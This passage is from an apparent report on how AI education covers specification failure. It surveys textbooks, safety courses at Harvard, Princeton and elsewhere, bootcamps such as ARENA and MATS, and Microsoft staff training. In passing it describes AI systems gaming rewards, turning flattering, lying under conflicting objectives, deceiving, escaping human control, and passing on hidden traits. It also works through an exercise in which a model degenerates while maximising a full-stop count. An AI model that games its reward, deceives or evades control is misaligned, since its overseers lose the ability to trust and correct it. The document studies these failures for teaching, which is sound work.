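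The chapter's position is probably a bigger weakness than its contents. A lecturer who teaches the book in order reaches it at the end of term, if at all. Prince does introduce ethics briefly in chapter 1. The chess example would have fitted well in the chapter on reinforcement learning, two chapters before the last.

### Three general machine learning books

Three other widely used books say much less about the subject.

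*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, predates modern chatbots and has no chapter on ethics or safety. Its chapter on optimisation does contain the central idea that developers often cannot directly optimise the performance measure they care about, so they minimise a different function and hope that performance improves too. A later chapter on practical method uses a spam filter to show that some errors are more harmful than others, much as Ng does. The book treats the gap between the measure and the function as a normal technical inconvenience. It doesn't discuss cases where minimising the function further makes the system worse at its intended task.

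Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* (2022) discusses the need for alignment in about one paragraph of its more than 800 pages. Near the end of the first chapter, Murphy warns that it is hard to write a loss function that captures everything people want, names reward hacking and the alignment problem, and mentions Russell's proposal that machines should infer the reward from human behaviour.

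*Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop, has no chapter on reinforcement learning, ethics or safety. It mentions training on human feedback in its chapter on transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. It also teaches students to give different errors different losses, using the example of a medical test in which missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Russell applied the same method to the photo classifier, and a lecturer could easily add his example. Without it, students don't learn how to tell when the losses they are given are wrong.

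### Books on language models

Textbooks on language models can't avoid the subject so easily, because they have to explain why developers train chatbots on human judgements. The best-known is *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a free online draft revised every few months. The first chapter of the 19 August 2026 release includes a section of about two pages called "Safety and Alignment".

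The section defines alignment as getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values, and immediately raises the question of whose needs and values. It then lists many harms, from emotional dependence and flattery to cyberattacks and job losses, and covers existential risk in one sentence. The list is useful, but it mostly covers bad outcomes, with little explanation of how an objective produces them.

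The explanation comes a few pages earlier, in a passage about evaluation. Before developers had language models to judge translations, they often scored a machine translation by counting the words it shared with a human one. Jurafsky and Martin use this metric to teach Goodhart's law, since developers who tune a system to the count may get more shared words instead of better translations. A lecturer would need to point out that a reward model can fail in the same way, because the safety section doesn't connect the two.

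In another good exercise from the chapter, students ask a chatbot a question, insist its answer was wrong whether or not it was, and see if it backs down. They then name the problem and design a way to measure how often it happens. By the standard of the four depths, this is practice in detecting a failure, and it takes a few minutes and no programming. In a further exercise, students consider what to measure when accuracy is a poor guide, for example when a model writes a poem or a job application.

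Jurafsky and Martin cover human-feedback training itself in less depth, at least in an earlier draft from August 2025. They called the learned reward a "noisy surrogate" for the true one. "Noisy" suggests random errors that more data would average out, whereas raters' preference for polished prose pushes every answer in the same direction. The draft had a heading for the limitations of learning from preferences, but no text under it.

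That draft also gave the formula that developers use to keep training under control:

quantity to maximise = reward − β × distance from the original model

The paper explains that without the last term, the model would forget most of what it learned earlier while being trained to get high rewards. This is true, but the term also limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward. It plays the same role as λ in the earlier example of plain and polished answers. A student who knows only about forgetting might lower β as soon as the model stops forgetting, and make the chatbot worse.

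Lecturers pick up such material quickly. O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment*, used the opening of this chapter in slides for an advanced course at the University of Massachusetts that autumn. Jurafsky and Martin also have an easy way to add exercises, as they had the AI model Claude Opus 5 suggest some for the 2026 release. Their chapter on agents was still unwritten, although a wrong objective can do more damage in an agent than in a chat.

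Lambert's book on human feedback, which came out in print in 2026, treats the problem more thoroughly than the other technical books. In the introduction to the online RLHF Book, Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and says this makes training prone to over-optimisation. A later chapter is entirely about over-optimisation, both as a measurable effect and as the broader observation that too much of this training makes models worse.

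In the accompanying *Lecture 9*, Lambert uses the flattering GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later. The training run had looked good on the company's own metrics, which makes the update a much better teaching example than the robot arm and its Lego block, because anyone watching the arm could see that it had failed.

The second half of Lambert's book is largely about what can go wrong in post-training, according to the launch post on Interconnects, *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. The online version is free and comes with a 12-hour course, code and suggested exercises. But Lambert wrote it for people who already have a computer science degree, so it will mostly reach specialists.

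Some other technical books treat the problem as ordinary engineering. *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a short chapter, "Rewards", that covers the scale and frequency of rewards and how they can be exploited, and ends with design guidelines. A book chapter about reinforcement learning for language models, on Manning's website, includes a section on reward hacking in production.

The table compares the main books. The depths refer to specification failure only.

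| Book | Edition | Where it comes up | Depth | Exercises on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Fourth, 2020 | Technical chapters and a late ethics chapter | Explained | On a separate website, if any |
| Sutton and Barto | Second, 2018 | Chapter 3 and the last chapter | Practised | The maze robot |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville | First, 2016 | Optimisation and practical method | Named, in other words | None |
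| Murphy | *An Introduction*, 2022 | End of chapter 1 | Named | None |
| Bishop and Bishop | First, 2024 | No section on it | Absent | None |
| Prince | First, 2023 | Closing ethics chapter | Explained | Discussion problems |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Draft of August 2026 | Chapter 1 | Practised | Measuring how often a chatbot backs down |
| Lambert | First, 2026 | Introduction and a full chapter | Explained | Suggested online |

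### A textbook for the subject

Dan Hendrycks, director of the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote a textbook about these risks. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is free to read online and opens with an overview of four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competition between countries and companies, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control.

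Hendrycks covers specification failure under rogue AIs, where he calls it "proxy gaming". It gets about three pages in this overview, followed by sections on goals that drift over time, systems that seek power and systems that deceive. He returns to the subject in a later chapter on the safety of individual AI systems. Other chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action and governance.

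Hendrycks explains machine learning in chapter 2, after a chapter on catastrophes, so the book suits students of law or public policy who have no technical training. It also gives machine learning students much of what their other textbooks lack, particularly on organisations and accidents. However, it introduces wrong objectives in the chapter about catastrophe, which could put off students who doubt forecasts of catastrophe.

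There is little public evidence that universities have adopted the book. The clearest sign of use is an online course that the Center for AI Safety itself runs. Mittal and colleagues found 75 Indian courses, of which at most seven could have listed the book, because the rest had no dedicated materials on AI ethics.

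## University courses on AI safety

A dedicated course can spend a term on problems that a general machine learning course fits into part of a lecture. The best-documented example is CS 2881R, Harvard's first course on AI safety, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025. Its students got far more practice with misaligned models than core courses and textbooks seem to offer. But the course had only about 65 students, who had to compete for places.

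### Getting into CS 2881R

For the 2025 course, 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak capped enrolment to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* he set applicants a "homework zero", due a month before the first lecture. They had to replicate emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to other areas. The staff then selected students based on their homework, interest and background.

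Everyone on the course had therefore tried to produce a misaligned model before hearing a lecture about one. The exercise gave them practice with misalignment that comes from the training examples and how the model generalises from them, which is not quite the same as practice with an objective that rewards the wrong thing.

Harvard's AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), required students to know proofs, probability, information theory and undergraduate machine learning. So the students had already learned to optimise objectives before they took a whole course in which they were encouraged to question them. Many were probably interested in safety already. One student, Jay Chooi, was helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group, according to Chooi and colleagues. But another wasn't "super crazy about safety" as a line of research, and a third had mainly been interested in bias, privacy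 and the environment.

### Replications, projects and weekly experiments

For the midterm assignment, students recreated a result from one of five papers and then changed something, such as the model, data or prompt wording. This is a sensible way to grade such work because a published figure is hard to recreate but easy to check. For the final project, usually done in groups of two to four, students extended a replication or tried something new, then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Each project had about $500 available to reimburse costs, though most students used much less.

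Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) describes a final project on subliminal learning, an effect where a model that learns from another model's output picks up the other model's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, even when the output is only lists of numbers. A developer who checked those lists would presumably find nothing suspicious.

In most weeks, volunteers also presented a small experiment related to the lecture, and Barak thought this was working well. The experiment proposed for the first lecture was to reverse homework zero by training a model on the output of a "good persona" and testing whether it then behaved better elsewhere. For the eighth lecture, "Scheming, Reward Hacking & Deception", it was to give models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and show how this leads them to lie. The readings for that week included the 2021 paper on the agent that kept collecting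 keys it couldn't use.

Only one of the course's 13 lectures had reward hacking in its title. Another covered model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, and the rest covered topics including security, economics, interpretability and military uses. A student whose projects were on other subjects could finish the course with only one lecture on reward hacking.

The autumn 2026 edition reached the subject slightly earlier. Barak lists an introduction as the first lecture, and the student notes in *ML Theory seminar*, a section of his blog, cover the next five:

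- cyber capabilities, with Nicholas Carlini
- how developers train and run language models, with Barak himself
- AI that improves itself, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo
- the economics of AI, with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones
- "Grading, Reward Hacking, and Alignment", with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on 8 October

Teaching grading and reward hacking in the same lecture makes sense, because a model hacks its reward by exploiting whatever grades its work. The students who wrote the notes included second-year undergraduates and people doing a master's degree alongside an MBA, so this graduate course now reaches some people who may never do research.

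### What the students thought

Harvard (2025) asked 65 students to evaluate the first edition of the course, and 44 responded. Of the 35 who gave an overall rating, 23 called the course excellent. The mean rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department.

The 30 who gave no overall rating may have liked it less. If they would have given it 3.5 on average, the mean for all 65 would be:

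(35 × 4.43 + 30 × 3.5) ÷ 65 = 4.0

That is no better than the department's average, although other courses have missing ratings too.

Students praised the guest speakers, the readings and the projects. They were less happy with the feedback on their work, which they rated 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Several complained that they learned about the projects late. Students spent about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class, and twice as many found it easy as found it difficult. Some wanted more technical depth. One student warned others not to expect to learn more machine learning, and another wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math".

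Of the 32 students who said whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit". One concluded that people who study what models can do should also follow safety research, since the same methods can make models both better and safer. Another still saw AI as a normal technology whose likely harms were job losses, scams and cyberattacks, but now took some risks of misalignment more seriously. These opinions were given at the end of term and don't show whether such courses change what people later do.

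The harshest critic, a student, wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student considered much of that work highly speculative and wanted the whole class to debate it and challenge the guest speakers. The student also objected that the course posted recordings of almost every meeting on YouTube, so nobody would want to say anything too controversial.

The complaint is understandable, since the 2025 schedule names at least ten visiting lecturers, including four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Barak explained that people at OpenAI, where he also works, were more likely to accept, and that he knew better which of them would suit the course. He gave some lectures himself, partly so that the course wouldn't be a series of guests' standard talks. In the syllabus, he disclosed his OpenAI job, told students they could take concerns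 to the school's administration, and wrote that he would count it as a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

Of the 29 students who answered a question about it, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. But in a separate anonymous questionnaire, which 21 students answered, students also expressed a fairly strong wish for more time to question guests and challenge contested claims. The critic seems to have been right that there was too little debate, even if few classmates would have put it so strongly.

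### Debates at Princeton, watermarks in San Diego

Students in Princeton's seminar *COS 598A* (spring 2025) earned 35% of their grade from debates about research papers. One student presented the paper, two criticized it and two defended it. The critics had to point to specific flaws, such as a missing experiment. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, as if reviewing it for a conference.

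Students could use this method on a company's paper as easily as on any other. Princeton also invited some of the same people as Harvard. At Princeton, Barak spoke about OpenAI's safety training and Carlini about evaluation.

The seminar spent one week on how to specify rewards and what happens when they are wrong, the next on overseeing models on tasks that most people can't do themselves, and a later one on monitoring and control. The seminar's suggested readings included Krakovna and colleagues on specification gaming and Khlaaf's argument for distinguishing safety from alignment, so students could debate whether alignment belongs in a safety course.

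UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) has a similar title to these courses but covers rather different material. Three of its 16 lectures were about watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-generated, and at least four were about attacks on models. One lecture covered safety alignment along with the rest of post-training. Another, on existential threats, included a session called "AI Doomers vs Boomers". This is a reasonable course on security and misuse, but a student could do well in it and still know little about wrong objectives.

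The Japanese course without coding labs, which Phan and colleagues taught at the Shibaura Institute of Technology, was shorter but spent a larger share of its time on alignment. In 2024, its 35 students, divided into seven groups, met for three and a half hours a week for seven weeks. The first two weeks covered machine learning, and the third introduced alignment. The fifth and sixth covered alignment in more depth, including the difference between a flawed objective and a model that learns the wrong goal from a sound one.

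| Course | Sessions mainly on objectives or oversight | What counts towards the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | One lecture on reward hacking and deception, one on model specifications | A replication and a final project |
| Princeton, spring 2025 | Three weeks, on rewards, oversight, and monitoring and control | Debates 35%, participation 15%, project 50% |
| UC San Diego, autumn 2025 | Part of one lecture | Homework 40%, project 25%, quiz 25%, reading and attendance 10% |
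| Phan and colleagues, 2024 | About three of seven weeks | Attendance 20%, midterm 30%, final project 50% |

Nineteen of the 35 Shibaura students answered the end-of-course survey. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two felt they had not achieved it at all. Phan and colleagues did not test students before and after the course, so these answers measure confidence rather than skill. Some students wanted code, or fewer guest lectures. The lecturers planned to add live demonstrations of a model failing, each lasting five to eight minutes. A course like this needs no computing budget, so it is much easier to copy than Harvard's. One group still turned its project into a workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

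### Courses that start from mathematics

Harvard's students mostly learned by experimenting on existing models, while other courses begin with theory. At the University of Pennsylvania, Roth, who works on game theory and learning theory, is teaching "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment" in autumn 2026. One of Roth's recent papers is about delegating decisions to misaligned agents.

*Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that the Fields Academy in Canada shares among universities, spends one week on proofs that a system will stay within certain limits and another on models of agents that seek power or accept correction. Russell's off-switch argument would fit well in the week on agents. The suggested readings include Hendrycks's textbook, so the book has some use outside the organisation that produced it.

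*About This Course*, the web page of an alignment course from winter 2024, explains why a lecturer might start this way. Nobody can experiment on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, but people can make precise statements about an idealised one, then change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions change. The conclusion of the off-switch argument, for example, can change if the person judges badly. The second half of the course covered practical work on language models. Combining the two approaches seems better than choosing one, because studying an idealised robot doesn't show how a real chatbot games its reward model.

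Stanford has two courses with very different aims. Its introduction to AI safety for undergraduates scheduled "Reward Functions, Alignment, and Human Preferences" in the second week, before students had to choose a project (Stanford, 2025). *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is about future systems and explicitly leaves out bias, misuse, misinformation and disagreements between people over what AI should do.

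MIT's *C42 AI Alignment* concentrates on the last of these. Two political scientists, one of whom also works in computing, teach the course, which is open to any undergraduate. They compare decisions by AI with those by bureaucracies, which also apply fixed rules to people the rules may not suit. The course has little overlap with Stanford's course on superintelligence.

### How many courses are there?

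Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count. The lecturer of the winter 2024 course believed it was the fifth regular course on alignment at a major university. There are clearly more now, since Penn and MIT have offered courses after Harvard, Princeton and Stanford, and the University of Massachusetts taught *CS 690S* (2026), on aligning what agents pursue with what people want. But nobody has applied one definition to all of them, and including UC San Diego's course would change what the count measures.

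In Germany, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) was a full lecture course for master's students, with weekly exercises. In the UK, Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days, with three hours of lectures on each of the first four. It covered the alignment problem, evaluation, interpretability and social questions, and its guests included Yoshua Bengio. Twelve hours of lectures can explain a good deal, but such a short course gives students much less time than a term-long one to build something and see how it fails.

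Phan and colleagues compared six courses and programmes outside Japan with three entries from Japanese universities. They found that the Japanese courses tended to teach ethics and general knowledge of AI, and had less structured practice in testing systems. At the University of Tokyo, for example, a course on AI and social justice had workshops, short presentations and a paper. All three Japanese entries scored "Limited" or "Limited / varies" for technical practice, while three of the other six got a clear "Yes".

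The comparison is presented as illustrative, and the courses differ in subject as well as country. Most of the foreign courses cover safety, alignment or trustworthy AI, whereas the Japanese ones cover ethics, governance or human-centred AI. The one foreign course on ethics, from MIT, also scored "Limited". Comparing safety courses with ethics courses within one country might therefore show much the same gap.

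None of these dedicated courses appears to be compulsory for a machine learning degree. At Harvard, 14 students gave a degree or department requirement as a reason for enrolling, but they could probably have met that requirement in other ways, since a course with capped places is unlikely to be compulsory for everyone. The courses are all in North America, Europe or Japan, so they don't show what universities in China teach.

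### Who pays, and what they might want

Universities pay most lecturers' salaries, but a new course takes time to prepare. Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered grants to cover that time. A mid-career academic could typically expect $30,000 to $50,000 for a summer's salary or time off from other teaching. The programme has closed for the foreseeable future, but one of the funder's grantmakers has said that help with administrative costs may be available to universities that want to run something like the Harvard seminar.

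Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* records a grant of $31,773 in August 2023 for Daniel Brown's course. Open Philanthropy also gave $58,141 to the University of Illinois for a course by Ben Levinstein that would cover alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy.

Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant to Princeton, of $500,000 over four years. It was for course development, teaching and research by two graduate students of Elad Hazan, to help them explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. Hazan's *Teaching* lists a seminar on AI safety and alignment in autumn 2023, which is the Princeton course in Phan and colleagues' comparison.

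Open Philanthropy offered the course grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and wanted alignment courses to discuss possible existential risks. Of the 17 entries on its list of past grantees, eight are about effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) or longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future), and only two have "alignment" in their titles. A student could easily but wrongly conclude that worrying about a bad objective requires accepting a whole philosophy.

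The funder can point to its terms in reply. It welcomed critical perspectives, did not hold lecturers to their original outlines, and encouraged but did not require them to publish the syllabus. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* suggests that lecturers had this freedom in practice. Of its seven sessions between 30 October and 20 November, one was about existential risk, one was about ethics, and five were technical, including one on faulty rewards and one on checking whether a robot's values match a person's. But a funder can influence teaching without interfering in any course, by choosing which ones to pay for.

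The funder said it would have been excited to fund some courses that ran without its money, including one by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. Russell helped teach this separate course even though he thinks safety should simply be part of AI.

Companies support some of these courses with free computing. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave UC San Diego's students access to Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The course page states that sponsors have no influence on grading or content. Harvard's students got OpenAI credits. Free computing lets students practise on real models, which is much of what ordinary courses lack, but it also gets them used to one company's tools early on.

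People who fear an AI catastrophe have a different worry from the Harvard student who found the course too trusting. They suspect that a lecturer who works for an AI company will concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass the company and ignore the objection that it should not be building such powerful systems at all. One reply is that the lecturer's job does little damage if the lecturer tells students how controversial it is. On this view, it matters more that people with the strongest fears about AI seldom get to teach such courses. Harvard's recordings help because anyone who suspects bias can watch what the company speakers told the students, though recording may have affected discussion in the room.

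## Bootcamps, online courses and student groups

Many people learn machine learning without a degree. Two of Andrew Ng's online programmes have about 1.86 million enrolments, and both teach people to build models. People who want to learn about alignment outside a university use a separate, much smaller set of bootcamps, fellowships and reading groups. Most of these look for applicants who already care about alignment, so few of Ng's students are likely to join them.

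### The mass courses

Ng launched his first online machine learning course in 2012, and over 4.8 million people have taken it. Its successor is the *Machine Learning Specialization*, which Ng created with Eddy Shyu, Aarti Bagul and Geoff Ladwig. It has about 95 hours of material, and students need only basic coding and high-school mathematics. Coursera's page for it lists 858,172 enrolments.

The outline runs from linear regression to reinforcement learning and lists overfitting but not alignment, reward hacking or oversight. This is weak evidence that the courses leave those topics out, because the outline also includes "Advice for Model Development", and Ng's advice at Stanford covered a test for a wrong objective. Coursera also tags two of the three courses with "Responsible AI". In one of those two, students build a recommender system and a reinforcement learning model, so Ng could naturally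 discuss Russell's example of clicks there, but the tag doesn't show whether he does.

The more advanced *Deep Learning Specialization*, by Ng, Younes Bensouda Mourri and Kian Katanforoosh, has 1,003,284 enrolments. None of its five courses has the "Responsible AI" tag. The third, a seven-hour course on structuring machine learning projects, covers how to evaluate and debug a model, so any lesson on choosing the right measure would probably be there.

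Millions of people have used Google's *Machine Learning Crash Course* since 2018. Its modules cover linear regression, data, neural networks, language models and, last on the list, fairness. The fairness module started as a 60-minute unit, according to Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning*.

Google's *Fairness* module warns that overall loss is not enough to judge a model. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time for 900 users and 68% of the time for another 100. Its overall accuracy is (882 + 68) ÷ 1,000 = 95%, which looks fine unless someone checks the smaller group. This teaches students to distrust a single score, which is a large part of oversight. But the module covers human biases that models pick up, so it wouldn't help with the cleaning robot. Google also lets experienced students skip to whichever modules they want, so some will skip this one.

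The table uses the same grades as the one for university courses.

| Programme | Learners, by the provider's count | Closest topic in the outline | Specification failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Specialization* | 858,172 enrolled | Advice for model development | No grade |
| *Deep Learning Specialization* | 1,003,284 enrolled | Structuring machine learning projects | No grade |
| Google's crash course | "Millions" since 2018 | Auditing predictions for fairness | Not listed |

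### Where people go to learn alignment

Student reading groups are the easiest programmes to fit around a degree. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by MAIA, a student group at MIT, met weekly for eight weeks in summer 2026 and set no work between meetings. One week covered misspecified rewards and the gap between what designers intend and what they write down. Another covered goal misgeneralisation and deception, and a third covered oversight. The programme seems to spend more time on alignment than most of the university courses on language models do, though its students only read and discuss.

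A student group can also update its curriculum quickly. MAIA's spring 2026 curriculum did not mention evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, but the summer version did. Harvard's student group, AISST, runs a similar program called the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which took applications for spring 2026 until 4 February. Most past participants were Harvard students, from undergraduates to doctoral students.

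People outside those universities can take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course that runs over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours per unit, then discuss the material for two hours in a group of about eight with an expert. The topics include RLHF, interpretability, evaluation and scalable oversight. Applicants need to know roughly how developers train a language model, and BlueDot offers a two-hour course for those who don't. The course description includes no coding, but graduates can apply for a separate 30-hour project.

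The Center for AI Safety's course, Introduction to ML Safety, is for people who already know deep learning. The center's *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* took eight weeks at five hours a week. The course's *Schedule* lists coding assignments for the lectures on attacks, anomaly detection, hidden "trojan" behaviour and machine ethics. The lecture on proxy gaming, Hendrycks's term for specification failure, has slides, notes and a recording but no coding assignment. It is also listed under "Monitoring" instead of "Alignment", so a student who picked lectures by heading could miss it.

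One lecture on that schedule is still marked as due to be completed in early 2023, so the course may not have changed much since. The Center has more recently recruited for its broader course on AI safety, ethics and society. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to a round running from November 2025 to February 2026.

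ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London. It expected to take about 30 people for its latest round, from 5 October to 6 November (ARENA, 2026). An optional first week covers neural networks. The next three weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation, and participants spend the last week on a project. Applicants must program well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and pass a coding test and an interview. ARENA pays for travel, food and housing.

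MATS is a research fellowship, so its participants learn mainly by working on a project with a mentor. The round ending on 4 December 2026 was set to last ten weeks (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a group of projects that measure how far models pursue the signals their overseers use instead of what the developers intended. Other fellows work on very different subjects, such as protective equipment against engineered pathogens, so a MATS fellowship doesn't guarantee practice with objectives.

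| Programme | Length | Background needed | Specification failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA reading group | 8 weekly meetings | None listed | Explained |
| BlueDot Impact, technical course | 30 hours | Basics of language models | No grade |
| Introduction to ML Safety | 8 weeks, 5 hours a week | Deep learning | Explained |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time | Python and university mathematics | Practised |
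| MATS | 10–12 weeks, usually full-time | Varies; no safety experience | Depends on the project |

### Paying a model for full stops

ARENA gets the highest grade because of a reinforcement learning exercise in which participants reward a language model for using full stops. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, an independent study guide to the material, explains how the exercise works.

The participant starts with a model that can only continue text. The model completes a prompt, and a short function counts the full stops in the completion. That count is the reward, and it replaces the reward model used in ordinary RLHF.

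A second component, the critic, predicts the score. Roughly, if it predicts 2 full stops and the completion has 5, the difference is +3 and training makes the words in that completion more likely. If the completion has none, the difference is −2 and training makes its words less likely.

The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the model gains from large changes on one batch of completions. In the guide's example, the model gains nothing more once a word is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the batch began. But the limit resets with each batch, so small changes can add up to a large one. A word with a 10% chance of appearing could reach 12% after one batch and 62% after ten (10% × 1.2¹⁰).

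As its score goes up, the model starts using terms like "U.S." and "Python 2.7.12", which contain extra full stops. It then produces short, choppy sentences, and eventually text that no longer reads like language.

The usual defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. This is the β term that Jurafsky and Martin explain as a guard against forgetting. With some invented numbers, the quantity the model maximises, full stops − β × distance, comes out like this:

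| What the model writes | Full stops | Distance from original | β = 0 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 2 | 0 | **2** | **2** | **2** |
| Short sentences | 6 | 2 | **6** | **3** | **0** |
| Strings of abbreviations | 30 | 20 | **30** | **0** | **−30** |

With no penalty, strings of abbreviations score highest. At β = 1.5, short sentences do, and at β = 3 the model scores highest by writing as it did before training. None of these settings improves the writing, because readers didn't want more full stops. The penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do, but doesn't fix the reward.

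A student who has watched this happen should understand much more easily why a rising reward curve doesn't prove success. arena-in-12-weeks tells students to read the generated text beside the score, because a rising number "is only half the story". The most instructive part is to run the training with and without the penalty, keeping everything else the same, but this is optional.

The failure is easy to see, as with the robot arm and its Lego block. Rewarding the model for sounding confident would be a harder test, because the results might look good to the student too.

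### Who ends up in which course

BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, while Ng's deep learning programme has had about a million enrolments. That ratio of 100 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference, since many people who enrol in an online course never finish it. If only 1% finished Ng's, that would be about 10,000 people, similar to BlueDot's total. But BlueDot also teaches governance and biosecurity, so its total includes people who never took the technical course. ARENA and MATS are far smaller. ARENA's eighth round, in May and June 2026, had 26 graduates.

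Expanding these programmes would not necessarily bring alignment to ordinary engineers, because of how they choose participants. ARENA (2026) had 571 applications for one round. Its first selection criterion was how likely applicants were to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. It also deliberately advertised through narrow channels, such as safety mailing lists and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Eight of the 26 participants already had jobs or fellowships in AI safety.

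This makes sense for a programme that wants to produce safety researchers. ARENA teaches skills that are just as useful for making models more powerful, and it would rather not train people who will use them for that. But ARENA therefore tends to turn away the sort of person Russell most wants to reach, an engineer who plans to build ordinary products and has never thought much about objectives. Only four participants had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, while twelve held or were studying for doctorates. All but one of the 26 planned to work in AI safety, and the other was heading for a neighbouring field.

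BlueDot is more likely to spread the idea. It says that hundreds of its 10,000 graduates now work on "making AI go well", which suggests that most do something else, and some presumably build AI systems. But it advertises the technical course to people who want to align and control AI. Someone who went straight from Ng's course to a job forecasting sales would have little reason to look for it.

The material is easier to get than a place on a programme. ARENA publishes its exercises online, so a motivated engineer could do the exercise on full stops without applying for anything. Many would not finish the whole curriculum, though. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports on a programme that teaches ARENA's material in weekly Saturday sessions. Its participants, who were keen enough to give up their Saturdays, put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average,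 and nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower.

### Do graduates owe their jobs to the course?

ARENA surveyed all 26 participants before the eighth round and again on the last day. Their confidence that they could implement RLHF, given a ready-made version of PPO, rose from 4.6 to 8.5 out of 10. They estimated that learning everything alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks. These are self-ratings, and ARENA didn't report testing participants' skills before and after. But building such a system for the first time is a large enough change that some of the gain must be real.

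The job figures are weaker evidence of the bootcamp's effect. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had confirmed them before the bootcamp began. Another six were applying for specific jobs, and ARENA credits itself with two of those applications. Nobody has measured what the participants would have done without the bootcamp, and people willing to spend five weeks studying AI safety would probably have looked for work in it anyway.

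MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but does not explain alongside the figure how it was calculated. A separate analysis of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because the 123 respondents chose whether to answer and successful alumni were more likely to do so. In one cohort, 94% were reported to be at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the two categories overlap heavily or some of the answers are in the wrong place.

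The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Respondents could give several answers, and the last three together were mentioned more than twice as often as skills. A fellowship can therefore help someone's AI safety career a lot without teaching them much they couldn't have learned elsewhere.

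MATS could get a better estimate by following the people it nearly accepted. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the applicants they reviewed and put some on a waiting list. People near the top of the waiting list who never got a place should be fairly similar to those who only just got one, so a difference in their later work would be decent evidence of what the fellowship adds. Some of those who missed out will have gone to ARENA or BlueDot instead, and for them the comparison would show only how much better MATS is than the next best programme.

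## What companies teach and what practitioners know

An engineer whose degree never covered wrong objectives might still learn about them from an employer. Microsoft and Google train their staff but publish little about what the training covers. Since February 2025, EU law has also required companies to work on their staff's understanding of AI, though a 2026 amendment weakened the requirement. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers are unfamiliar with the vocabulary of alignment, but that about half consider the problem important once somebody explains it to them.

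### Microsoft's 99%

Microsoft gives the most detail about what it teaches. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes required and optional courses on "responsible AI", the company's name for the principles, rules and checks that govern its AI work. Microsoft tailors the courses to engineering, sales, policy and legal staff.

| Training | Reach | Required? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
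| Trust Code | 99% of employees | Apparently | Business conduct, including responsible AI |
| Learning paths for different roles, new in 2026 | Not given | Not stated | Responsible AI |
| Sessions in a machine learning and data science programme | Over 4,000 attendees since January 2026 | Not stated | Responsible AI |
| Workshops on threat modelling for agents | Over 3,000 engineers | Not stated | What could go wrong with an agent, and how to prevent it |

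The 99% is the completion rate for Microsoft's general training in business conduct, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training* gave the same figure for responsible AI training when Microsoft published its first report of this kind in 2024. A rate that high shows that Microsoft makes people take the course. But the course has to suit lawyers and salespeople as well as engineers, so it probably doesn't explain how a reward function can go wrong.

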